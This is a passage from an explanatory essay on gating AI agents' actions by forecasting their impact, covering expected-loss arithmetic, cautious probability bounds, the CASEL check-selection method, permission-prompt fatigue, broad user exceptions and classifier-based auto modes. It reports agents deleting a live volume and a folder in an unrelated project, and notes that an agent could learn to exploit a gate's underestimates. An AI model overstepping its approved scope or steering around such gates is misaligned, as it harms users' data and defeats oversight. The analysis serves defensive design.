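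Recovery also depends on the kind of deletion. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted a group of tables asked for the same kind of recovery PocketOS had received. Someone replied that the two cases were "very different scenarios", because PocketOS had lost a whole volume, and Railway maintains safeguards against that. A gate therefore can't assume that Railway can restore whatever an agent deletes there. A recent test restore of the same kind of data would be much better evidence that a deletion can be undone.

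### Forecasts that go out of date

A forecast can be correct when the gate receives it and wrong by the time the action runs. In the UT Austin lecture's example, an agent is preparing to publish a makeup quiz for one student. The person approving it sees which student it is for, the opening and closing times, and a digital fingerprint of the questions. The approval also depends on the quiz still being unpublished and nobody having attempted it yet.

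The approval works once and expires after 15 minutes. Just before publishing, the software repeats its checks. If the questions or the list of students has changed, it stops and prepares a new request. These checks protect against changes to the facts they cover, but somebody has to choose those facts.

A short gap also remains between the last check and the action. The system that performs the action can close it by making the check part of the action. For example, `git push --force-with-lease` overwrites the remote branch only if it is still where the user expects it to be, so the push won't erase a colleague's newer work.

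### Small losses that add up

Suppose an agent deletes the oldest backup whenever it needs space on a disk that holds 30 daily backups. The first deletion does little harm because 29 backups remain. But if the backup program has stopped making new ones, the agent eventually deletes the last copy. The forecast "this removes one old backup" is correct each time, but it is a mistake to rate every deletion as having the same small impact, because the impact grows as fewer copies remain.

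The gate can catch this by counting the remaining copies before each deletion. The problem is harder to catch when each action affects something different, such as one customer's discount or one colleague's file, because no single count shows the total.

### Weighing the loss against the gain

Because a forecast may be wrong, the gate has to decide under uncertainty. The simplest rule is to compare the average loss with what the user gains if the action goes ahead:

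> Permit the action if *probability of harm × loss < value of proceeding*.

Suppose an agent wants to delete a volume it believes is unused, and there is a 0.1% chance that the volume is live. If the backups are elsewhere, a mistake costs $2,000 in staff time and lost business, so the expected loss is 0.001 × $2,000 = $2. If proceeding without an interruption is worth $5, the gate should permit the deletion. But if the backups are on the same volume, a mistake costs $2 million. The expected loss is then $2,000, and the gate should refuse.

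Dividing the value by the loss gives the highest probability of harm that the gate should accept. It is 0.25% for the $2,000 loss and one in 400,000 for the $2 million loss, so no single probability threshold suits both cases.

Now suppose the gate doesn't know where the backups are, but there is a 1% chance that they share the volume. The expected loss is

> 0.001 × (0.99 × $2,000 + 0.01 × $2,000,000) = $21.98.

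About $20 of this expected loss comes from the unlikely case of shared backups. If the forecaster reported only the most likely loss, $2,000, the gate would permit an action it should refuse. Overlooking shared backups can make the expected loss a thousand times too small, while doubling the probability of harm only doubles it. When rare losses are this large, the estimate of their size usually matters most. But the probability can also be badly wrong if the agent is certain that a live database is temporary.

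The value of proceeding also depends on the alternative. Sending the action to a person for approval, where possible, prevents a loss only when the person notices the mistake. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, human review of the action with the $2 expected loss would prevent 27 cents of it, which is probably less than the interruption costs. Review of the action with the $2,000 expected loss would prevent $272 but leave $1,728, so the gate should still refuse that action unless a better check is available.

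The same arithmetic applies to choosing how strict a classifier should be. In the earlier example with 50 dangerous actions in 10,000, the reasoning stage of Anthropic's classifier prevented about 155 false blocks for each extra dangerous action it let through. If a false block costs 50 cents, the stage is worthwhile if the extra dangerous actions cost less than about $78 each on average.

The rule treats a 0.1% chance of losing $2 million as equivalent to a $2,000 bill, but a company with $1 million in the bank could pay the bill and would not survive the loss. The operator can therefore cap the amount that any unattended action may risk losing, however unlikely the loss.

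### The same small risk, 2,000 times

A 0.05% chance of harm may be acceptable for one action. If an agent takes 2,000 such actions and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does harm is

> 1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To keep the chance of harm over the whole series at 1%, the risk of each action would have to be about one in 200,000. Someone would need about 600,000 independent trials, all without harm, to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

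The risks may not be independent, because one false belief can affect many actions. Suppose one computer in 2,000 has a settings file that labels a live database as a test one, and an agent takes 2,000 actions on each computer. Every action does harm on the computer with the wrong label, and none does harm elsewhere. Each action still has a 0.05% chance of harm on average, but the chance that a series contains any harm is also 0.05%, rather than the 63% it would be if the risks were independent. The average is still one harmful action per series, so shared mistakes make harmful series much rarer but much worse when they occur.

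A running total of expected losses gives the right average loss overall, whether or not the risks are related, provided that the losses add up. They don't if two actions delete the same database, because it can only be lost once. Even when the total is right, the operator can't tell from it whether to prepare for frequent small accidents or for a rare disaster.

### Averages and cautious bounds

The sums so far took the probability of harm as known. In practice, the forecaster may have several explanations of what it sees, each with a different probability. Here is an invented example in which an agent wants to reset a database:

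| What the database is | How plausible this is, given the evidence | Chance of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| A test database | 90% | 0% |
| A test database that a few customers also use | 8% | 20% |
| The live database | 2% | 90% |

The average, weighted by plausibility, is 0.08 × 20% + 0.02 × 90% = 3.4%. This is the right number for the expected-loss rule if the loss is the same in each case and the forecaster is calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies, so about 3.4% of the actions it gives a 3.4% chance of harm do harm.

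A forecaster that is well calibrated overall may still fail in the cases that cause accidents, just as a self-check with high accuracy may. The forecaster may give far too low a probability of harm whenever it has misidentified the action's target.

A more cautious approach uses the highest probability of harm given by any reasonably plausible explanation. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The true probability of harm therefore can't exceed the highest estimate from any member, so the gate can use that estimate as an upper bound.

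Real explanations aren't equally plausible, so the gate needs a cutoff, *α*. The gate ranks the explanations from most to least plausible and keeps each one that has at least a fraction *α* of the combined plausibility of itself and everything ranked above it. With *α* = 5%, the gate drops the live-database explanation, because 2% is less than 5% of the total. It keeps the test database with a few customers, and the bound is 20%. With *α* = 1%, it keeps all three explanations, and the bound is 90%.

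Bengio and colleagues proved that this bound holds at every step, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, if

> *α* < *δ* × (the plausibility of the true explanation before any evidence).

The proof works because the true explanation produces the evidence. Bad luck can lower its plausibility, but the chance that it ever falls below *δ* times its starting value is at most *δ*. If the live-database explanation started at 10% and the operator accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, *α* must be below 0.5%. The bound is then 90%, and the gate will probably block the reset until there is better evidence.

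A simpler version keeps only the explanation with the highest product of plausibility and chance of harm. It eventually works if the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, but Bengio and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic, and an agent's own actions change what it observes. There is also no general figure for how many observations it needs.

Both versions require the true explanation to be among those considered. If every explanation for the September mirror had involved only ordinary folders, even the most pessimistic estimate would have left out the damage to the live project. The guarantee also depends on exact plausibilities, which usually take too much computation to work out. A trained model could approximate them, but an agent might then learn to propose actions whose danger the model underestimates.

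Bengio and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simple game. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown average rewards, for up to 25 turns. If a reward exceeded a certain level, the game "exploded" and ended. The researchers ran 10,000 games with each gate. With a very low *α*, the cautious gate rejected almost everything, so the game rarely exploded but the agent earned little reward. With *α* near 1, the gate rejected few actions and the game often exploded. At intermediate values, it performed much like the averaging gate, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The averaging gate also prevented every explosion when the researchers set a strict enough limit on the probability of harm.

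A limit of 10% per turn was too loose even for a gate that used the true probabilities. Bengio and colleagues point out that taking a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives about a 93% chance of an explosion.

A later method gets a cautious bound from past records without listing any explanations. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures the average loss among past actions that the gate would have run without a check, then adds a margin for chance, which shrinks as the number of records grows. With 40,000 simulated records, the margin was about 0.010 on a scale where the worst possible loss is 1. The true average loss was 0.0048, but the method couldn't guarantee a limit below 0.015 without making the gate stricter.

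This guarantee applies only if future actions resemble the recorded ones. It also covers the average over all the actions the gate allows without a check, so it can't show that a particular deletion is safe.

### Choosing a check for each action

Finding out more is often the best response to uncertainty. In the example with the volume, the expected loss was $21.98 when the location of the backups was unknown, so the gate should refuse and the user gains nothing. If the gate first reads the hosting company's documentation, there is a 99% chance that the documentation will show the backups are elsewhere, which makes the deletion worth $5 − $2 = $3. Otherwise the gate refuses. Reading the documentation is therefore worth 0.99 × $3 = $2.97 on average, which is probably much more than it costs.

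Zhang and colleagues designed CASEL to choose among checks automatically. For each proposed action, it estimates five things:

- the probability that the action is wrong
- the consequence if it is, from 0 to 1, based on a fixed severity for the tool and adjusted for the size of the action, such as the number of records
- whether the action only reads, or is reversible, partly recoverable or irreversible
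- how unclear the user's intent is
- how old the evidence is

If the intent is too unclear, CASEL asks the user to clarify, and if the evidence is too old, it looks again. Otherwise it calculates a cost for each available option and picks the cheapest:

> cost = share of errors that the check misses × probability × consequence + cost of the check.

The cost of the check includes computing and people's time. The table below applies the formula to three invented actions, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. It uses the effectiveness and costs that Zhang and colleagues assumed:

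| Action | Consequence if wrong | Run directly | Verify | Try in a sandbox | Ask a person to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search some records | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.024 | – | – |
| Edit a file | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.054 | 0.045 | – |
| Send a payment | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.087 | – | 0.060 |

CASEL would run the search directly, try the edit in a sandbox and refer the payment to a person. A gate based only on the probability of error would treat all three alike.

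Zhang and colleagues tested CASEL in a simulation with no real agents or tools. Each run had 6,000 tasks of 20 actions, of which 58% only read something, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. They repeated it 20 times. All the gates in the table except "no gate" could use the same checks and spent the same amount on computing:

| How the gate chose actions to check | Tasks with a serious failure | Average harm per task | Actions sent to a person | Tasks with no failed action |
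|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 32.76% | 0.428 | 0% | 29.5% |
| Highest probability of error | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% | 48.8% |
| Largest consequence | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Highest probability × consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% | 46.3% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% | 47.0% |

CASEL roughly halved the rate of serious failures compared with a gate that ranked actions by their probability of error. A gate that multiplied that probability by the consequence did slightly better than CASEL on both measures of harm, but it sent 45% more actions to people, so CASEL's advantage over it was saving people time. Most of CASEL's safety improvement came from choosing the check according to whether the action was reversible. When Zhang and colleagues restricted CASEL to verifying actions, the rate of serious failures rose to 15.53%.

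Ranking actions by consequence alone prevented more serious failures than ranking them by probability alone, which fits the argument that the size of the consequence matters most. Halving CASEL's consequence estimates also raised its serious failure rate more (to 18.8%) than halving its probability estimates did (to 16.6%), but this difference probably comes from a cutoff in the simulation. The formula multiplies the two estimates, so halving either one has the same effect on the result. However, the simulation allowed a person to review an action only if its estimated consequence was at least 0.55, and halving the consequence estimates put every action below that.

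A running risk budget raised the rate of serious failures here to 11.82% with the same amount of computation. After the small risks of earlier actions exhausted the budget, CASEL used its checks on low-risk actions late in the task. Mohammadi's budget worked better in the simulated purchasing department, where the harm to be limited was the total money at risk.

In the simulation, when the user's intent was missing for 10% of actions, asking for clarification reduced serious failures from 19.1% to 8.4%. Verifying the action or trying it in a sandbox couldn't correct errors caused by missing intent, because neither reveals what the user wanted.

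All these results depend on Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about how well the checks work. Their simulated reviewers missed only 4% of errors, while the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands. If reviewers missed 86% of errors, the expected loss from asking a person about the payment in the example would rise from 0.060 to 0.191. That is more than the 0.160 for running it unchecked, and CASEL would verify it instead. The rules that sent the most actions to people would lose much of their advantage.

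The simulation also has only one "verify" option, which is equally effective for every action, but the real accidents called for different checks. Listing the files would have exposed the problem with the mirror, but would not have shown that PocketOS's backups were on the volume the agent was about to delete.

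## Whether cautious defaults bring back lists of permitted actions

Sometimes no affordable check can establish what an action will do, and the gate needs a rule for those cases. The usual rule is a cautious default, which treats an action with unknown consequences as a high-impact one. One objection is that this default gradually restores the lists that impact-based authorization was supposed to make unnecessary:

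1. The gate treats any action whose consequences it can't predict as high-impact.
2. An agent with open-ended tasks keeps proposing such actions.
3. The gate blocks them or asks a person about them.
4. People get tired of the interruptions and add exceptions.
5. The exceptions accumulate into a list of permitted actions.

The objection rests on the enumeration problem, which is that nobody can list in advance every action an open-ended task will need or every harmful action.

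### Two old arguments about defaults

The cautious default comes from the principle that a system should forbid everything except what somebody has explicitly permitted, which Saltzer and Schroeder called "fail-safe defaults" in their 1975 paper. They argued that people then notice mistakes quickly, because a user who is refused something the designer forgot to permit will complain. When a designer instead forgets to forbid something, the mistake can go unnoticed because everything appears to work.

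The same difference explains why exceptions accumulate. Users add exceptions because false blocks are visible and annoying, but nobody notices that an exception is too broad until it allows a harmful action.

Marcus Ranum's "The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security" (2005; reproduced by SamT in *Easy Read*, 2010) made the complaint against listing bad things well known. Ranum calls the practice "enumerating badness". A typical antivirus program of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs installed, so listing those 30 and blocking everything else was much easier than listing the viruses.

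A list of permitted programs works poorly for agents. One of the 30 programs might be Python, which runs code written in the Python language. An agent can write new code for every task, and permitting Python permits all of it. Ranum's argument depends on the list of good things being short, but an agent's useful actions are as open-ended as its harmful ones.

### From prompts to exceptions

How often an agent proposes something new depends on what counts as new. For *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) collected 50 real sessions from six developers to test ConLeash, a program that compares an agent's tool calls with the user's earlier approvals. Of the 1,435 calls, 291 (about six per session) went beyond what the user had approved. In one session, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another. Many of these calls may have been harmless, but a gate that required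 approval for all of them would have interrupted one call in five.

A gate that evaluates consequences can interrupt far less often. At Gusto, one of the companies Anthropic describes as using auto mode, the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions.

There is strong evidence that people tire of prompts. In the experiment with planted commands, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew. The most quoted figure is weaker evidence. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, but a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 99% if 99 prompts in 100 were harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they do push back on some questions, though they may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach.

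Uninformative prompts make the problem worse. Prompts that showed a command but not its effects contributed to 31 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues studied. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking.

People don't treat all prompts alike, though. In interviews reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they looked more closely at requests that were risky, unexpected, or made in unfamiliar settings. A gate that rarely prompts people may therefore get more careful answers.

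Users add exceptions, as the fourth step predicts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule by hand that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules permit almost anything. Anthropic puts the share at 5% for rules that allow every shell command and another 43% for rules that allow an interpreter such as Python to run any code. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad if those percentages are of all active users, or just under half did if they are of users with rules.

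The objection that users will rebuild a list of permitted actions is too optimistic in one respect. Users who allowed all Python code went back to permitting by default, the practice Ranum criticised, rather than listing specific actions. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

### The lists inside auto mode

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, and it sets aside users' broadest rules for allowing commands so that risky commands still reach the classifier. Claude Code therefore needs its own list of which rules are too broad, and Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete." Narrow rules stay in force, but they can allow more than they appear to. For example, a rule that allows a particular test command also allows it with an unexpected option that deletes something.

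The classifier's block rules and exceptions are lists too. But many of the block rules describe effects rather than specific commands, such as disabling a system's logs or causing irreversible loss, so the classifier can apply them to commands nobody anticipated.

The list of trusted destinations fits the objection better. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier initially trusts only the working folder and the current project's repositories. It treats every unlisted destination as external, so it may block an agent from sending code to another of the company's repositories until somebody adds that repository to the list. Anthropic suggests starting with the most important destinations and adding the rest as blocks come up. If several blocks occur and the user still has no entries, Claude Code offers to draft some from the addresses, storage locations and command names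 in recent sessions, which partly automates the objection's fourth step.

But most of these entries name places, and one place can cover many actions. If a company adds its internal software registry, the agent can install any package from it without a separate entry. A company has a limited number of such places, and they change more slowly than the commands its agents write. If the user wants an action only once, the guide recommends saying so in the next message instead of adding an entry to the list. Anthropic reports that Garner Health, which has 550 employees, no longer relies on hand-maintained lists of commands.

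### Fewer effects than actions

The main reply to the objection is that a policy about effects can be much shorter than a policy about actions. Suppose an agent has 40 tools, works on 25 kinds of object and can be in any of 6 situations, such as a test environment or a live system. A list that covers every combination needs

> 40 × 25 × 6 = 6,000 entries.

A policy that distinguishes 12 kinds of effect, such as deleting data or spending money, at 4 sizes each, needs only

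> 12 × 4 = 48 entries.

A new tool adds 150 combinations to the first list but usually nothing to the second, because most new tools have the same kinds of effects as existing ones, such as deleting data or spending money.

The numbers are invented, but Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested an even shorter policy with 35 people who had no software background. It had four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Participants set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", then supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task.

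The participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most of the rules settled nothing in advance. One reason is that the same kind of effect can be right in one case and wrong in another. A ban on spending would have stopped the agent from booking the airport ride the task required, while permission to spend would have let it buy a $25 lounge pass nobody had asked for. This isn't the only reason, because 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask" for access to private information, even though every such access in the test was unwanted.

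Yan suggests more specific rules, based on details such as the recipient, the amount or the purpose. Such rules might reduce the number of questions, but they also lengthen the policy. If each of the 48 entries in the example distinguishes five kinds of recipient, five purposes and five kinds of data, the policy has

> 48 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 6,000 entries.

Most of those combinations could share a rule, but a policy about effects stays short only if the user can accept the same answer for many different cases.

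### When the list moves into the forecaster

Even with only 48 entries, something must match each of the 6,000 combinations to the right entry. If somebody writes these matches in a table, it has 6,000 rows, and the list is then in the forecaster instead of the policy.

Yan tested whether a language model could replace such a table. Claude Sonnet 5 read each tool's name, description and input format, and labelled what the tool could do. On 100 tools not used to develop its instructions, its labels for the type of action exactly matched the human annotators' labels 69% of the time. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. Because of labelling errors, the rules let through 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The test deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rates for ordinary tools may be lower.

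These errors also affect the objection's first step. A cautious default takes effect only when the forecaster's confidence falls below a threshold, which happened for only 3 of 120 tools. Referring those cases to the user reduced the 14% to 11%. An overconfident forecaster therefore causes fewer interruptions than the objection implies, but it does so by permitting actions whose effects it has predicted wrongly.

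Moving the list into the forecaster can still be worthwhile, because people can check a forecast. If one company establishes that a version of a tool deletes files, the result holds for everyone who uses that version in the same way. Permissions don't transfer like this, since two users with the same tool may want different things.

A forecaster can also work out an effect without having an entry for it. For example, a program that reads Makefiles doesn't need an entry for each Makefile. A trial run doesn't need an entry for each program either, and it gives users far fewer reasons to add exceptions because the approver blocks fewer harmless commands. CAPER's approver blocked 61.8% of them when it received predictions and 1.0% when it received observed effects.

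Trial runs still depend on somebody listing what to measure, such as changed files, attempted connections and deleted database rows. But designers have to add to this list only when they discover a new kind of effect, and most new commands don't produce one. For effects outside the copy, such as emails and payments, the gate may still need a list of trusted destinations like the one in auto mode.

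A classifier that learns from examples has no explicit list, and it can classify commands that weren't in its training data. But it may classify them less well. The model trained on WebGuard's data, for example, did worse on unfamiliar kinds of website. If designers respond by collecting examples from each new kind of site, the training set becomes another list to maintain.

### Learning from earlier decisions

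Another way to limit exceptions is to make each one cover similar cases. Li and colleagues warn that a policy built only from single approvals "will grow indefinitely", because agents keep varying their calls in small ways, for example by changing the name of a temporary file. ConLeash therefore describes each call by four properties:

- where the data comes from
- where the data goes
- whether the data is sensitive
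- which effects the call has, out of reading, writing, deleting, executing code and starting another process

A new call runs without a prompt if all four properties fall within something the user has already approved. Suppose the user lets the agent read `main.py` and chooses the option that covers the whole folder. The agent can then read `utils.py` without asking, but it can't delete the file or send it to an outside address.

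In a study of ConLeash with 16 people and nine tasks, earlier approvals covered 41.9% of the tool calls. Participants gave lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% under an ordinary interface, and every lasting permission in ConLeash had a limited scope. This seems a better outcome than broad shell rules, although the study was small.

ConLeash also relies on a language model to connect actions with effects. The model takes 4.69 seconds to describe a call, while comparing the description with the user's rules takes 8.2 milliseconds. Inconsistent descriptions caused most of the unnecessary prompts. Some rules depend on distinctions that the four properties don't capture. ConLeash couldn't enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events" because it couldn't distinguish a colleague's email address from an outsider's. A designer would have to extend the vocabulary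 to support that rule.

A gate could also predict what the user would decide. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people and asked them whether an imagined assistant could share certain data with certain tools, such as passport details with a travel service. A language model then predicted further decisions from each person's background, earlier answers and, where available, the answers of similar people. Its accuracy depended on how much of the person's history it received:

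| Share of the person's history given to the model | Queries in that history | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 66.9% |
| A quarter | 1–4 | 77.7% |
| Half | 2–8 | 82.1% |
| Three quarters | 3–12 | 83.7% |
| All | 4–16 | 85.1% |

Without any history, the model did slightly worse than approving every request, which would have scored 69% on these decisions. The first few answers improved its accuracy a lot, and later ones much less. So the model didn't need a separate answer for every new kind of data, but its accuracy was levelling off at about 85%. It would have granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused.

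When the model decided only the requests it was confident about, it was right 94.4% of the time but covered only 25.9% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, it would decide 259, get about 15 of those wrong and return the other 741 to the user. The test may have been easier than real use, because Wu, Yang and colleagues scored the model only on "always share" and "never share" answers and left out decisions where the person wanted to be asked again.

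Past decisions can be a poor guide even when the model predicts them well. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed certain data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time, and a model that imitates them will repeat the mistake. Such a model also learns what people want rather than what an action will do, so a history of approving `make clean` doesn't help the gate recognise a workspace where the command deletes the source code.

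### Blocking, asking and running on a copy

Blocking an action puts less pressure on users to add exceptions than asking them about it does, but the objection's third step treats the two as equivalent. After a block, the agent can often find another way to do the job without involving anyone. The user has a reason to add an exception only if there is no other way or if the gate keeps blocking the same harmless action. If there is no other way, however, the task stops. Auto mode, for example, ends the session after repeated blocks when nobody is present to ask.

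In Yan's study, asking users whether to allow an action often led them to approve unwanted ones. Under the four-rule policy, participants approved 133 of the 199 unwanted actions they were asked about, or 66.8%. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the unwanted ones. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first covers only actions that participants had chosen to be asked about. But the share of unwanted actions blocked overall was also about 20 percentage points lower in the four-rule group, even though its participants received an average of 10.9 prompts each, compared with 18 in the other group. Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful in this test, where no real money or data was at stake.

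A third possible default is to permit an unknown action only on a copy. The action needs no exception because it can't yet affect anything the user cares about, and running it there reveals many of its consequences. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described a similar practice of giving agents more freedom inside a sandbox and requiring approval for anything beyond it.

An operator can combine the three. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent proposes 100 actions with unknown consequences in a week. If 85 can run on a copy, and the agent finds another way to do 10 of the remaining 15 after the gate blocks them, the user gets 5 questions instead of 100. The objection therefore depends largely on sending every unknown action to a person.

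### Whether the exceptions level off

The objection makes a prediction that an operator can test. As new tasks arrive, the operator records every exception that users or administrators add and checks whether the total levels off. Here are three invented patterns:

| How exceptions accumulate | After 100 tasks | After 1,000 | After 10,000 | Added in the next 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They level off | 20 | 59 | 60 | 0 |
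| They slow down but never stop | 20 | 63 | 200 | 1 |
| They grow steadily | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20 |

The totals are identical after 100 tasks, so we can't distinguish the patterns in a short trial. In the second pattern, the total grows without limit, but one new exception per 100 tasks is a small burden. The objection is strongest if the number of new exceptions per task doesn't fall.

The tasks have to be new, since any list would stop growing if old tasks were repeated. The operator also has to measure how much each exception permits. A user who allows every shell command will never need another shell exception, so the list will stop growing even though it permits harmful commands. One way to detect this is to check regularly how many of a fixed set of harmful test actions the exceptions would let through.

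The count should also include additions to the forecaster, such as new tool labels, trusted destinations and kinds of effect. Otherwise the policy could stay at 48 entries while engineers add thousands of rows to the forecaster. Running an ordinary list of permitted actions on the same tasks would also help, because even if impact-based authorization needs a growing list, it could need far fewer additions than the method it replaces.

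The published figures don't settle whether cautious defaults bring back lists of permitted actions. Anthropic reports how many users have written a shell rule, but not how many more rules each of them adds later. Li and colleagues found that earlier approvals covered 41.9% of calls, but they studied nine tasks, too few to show whether the list levels off or keeps growing.
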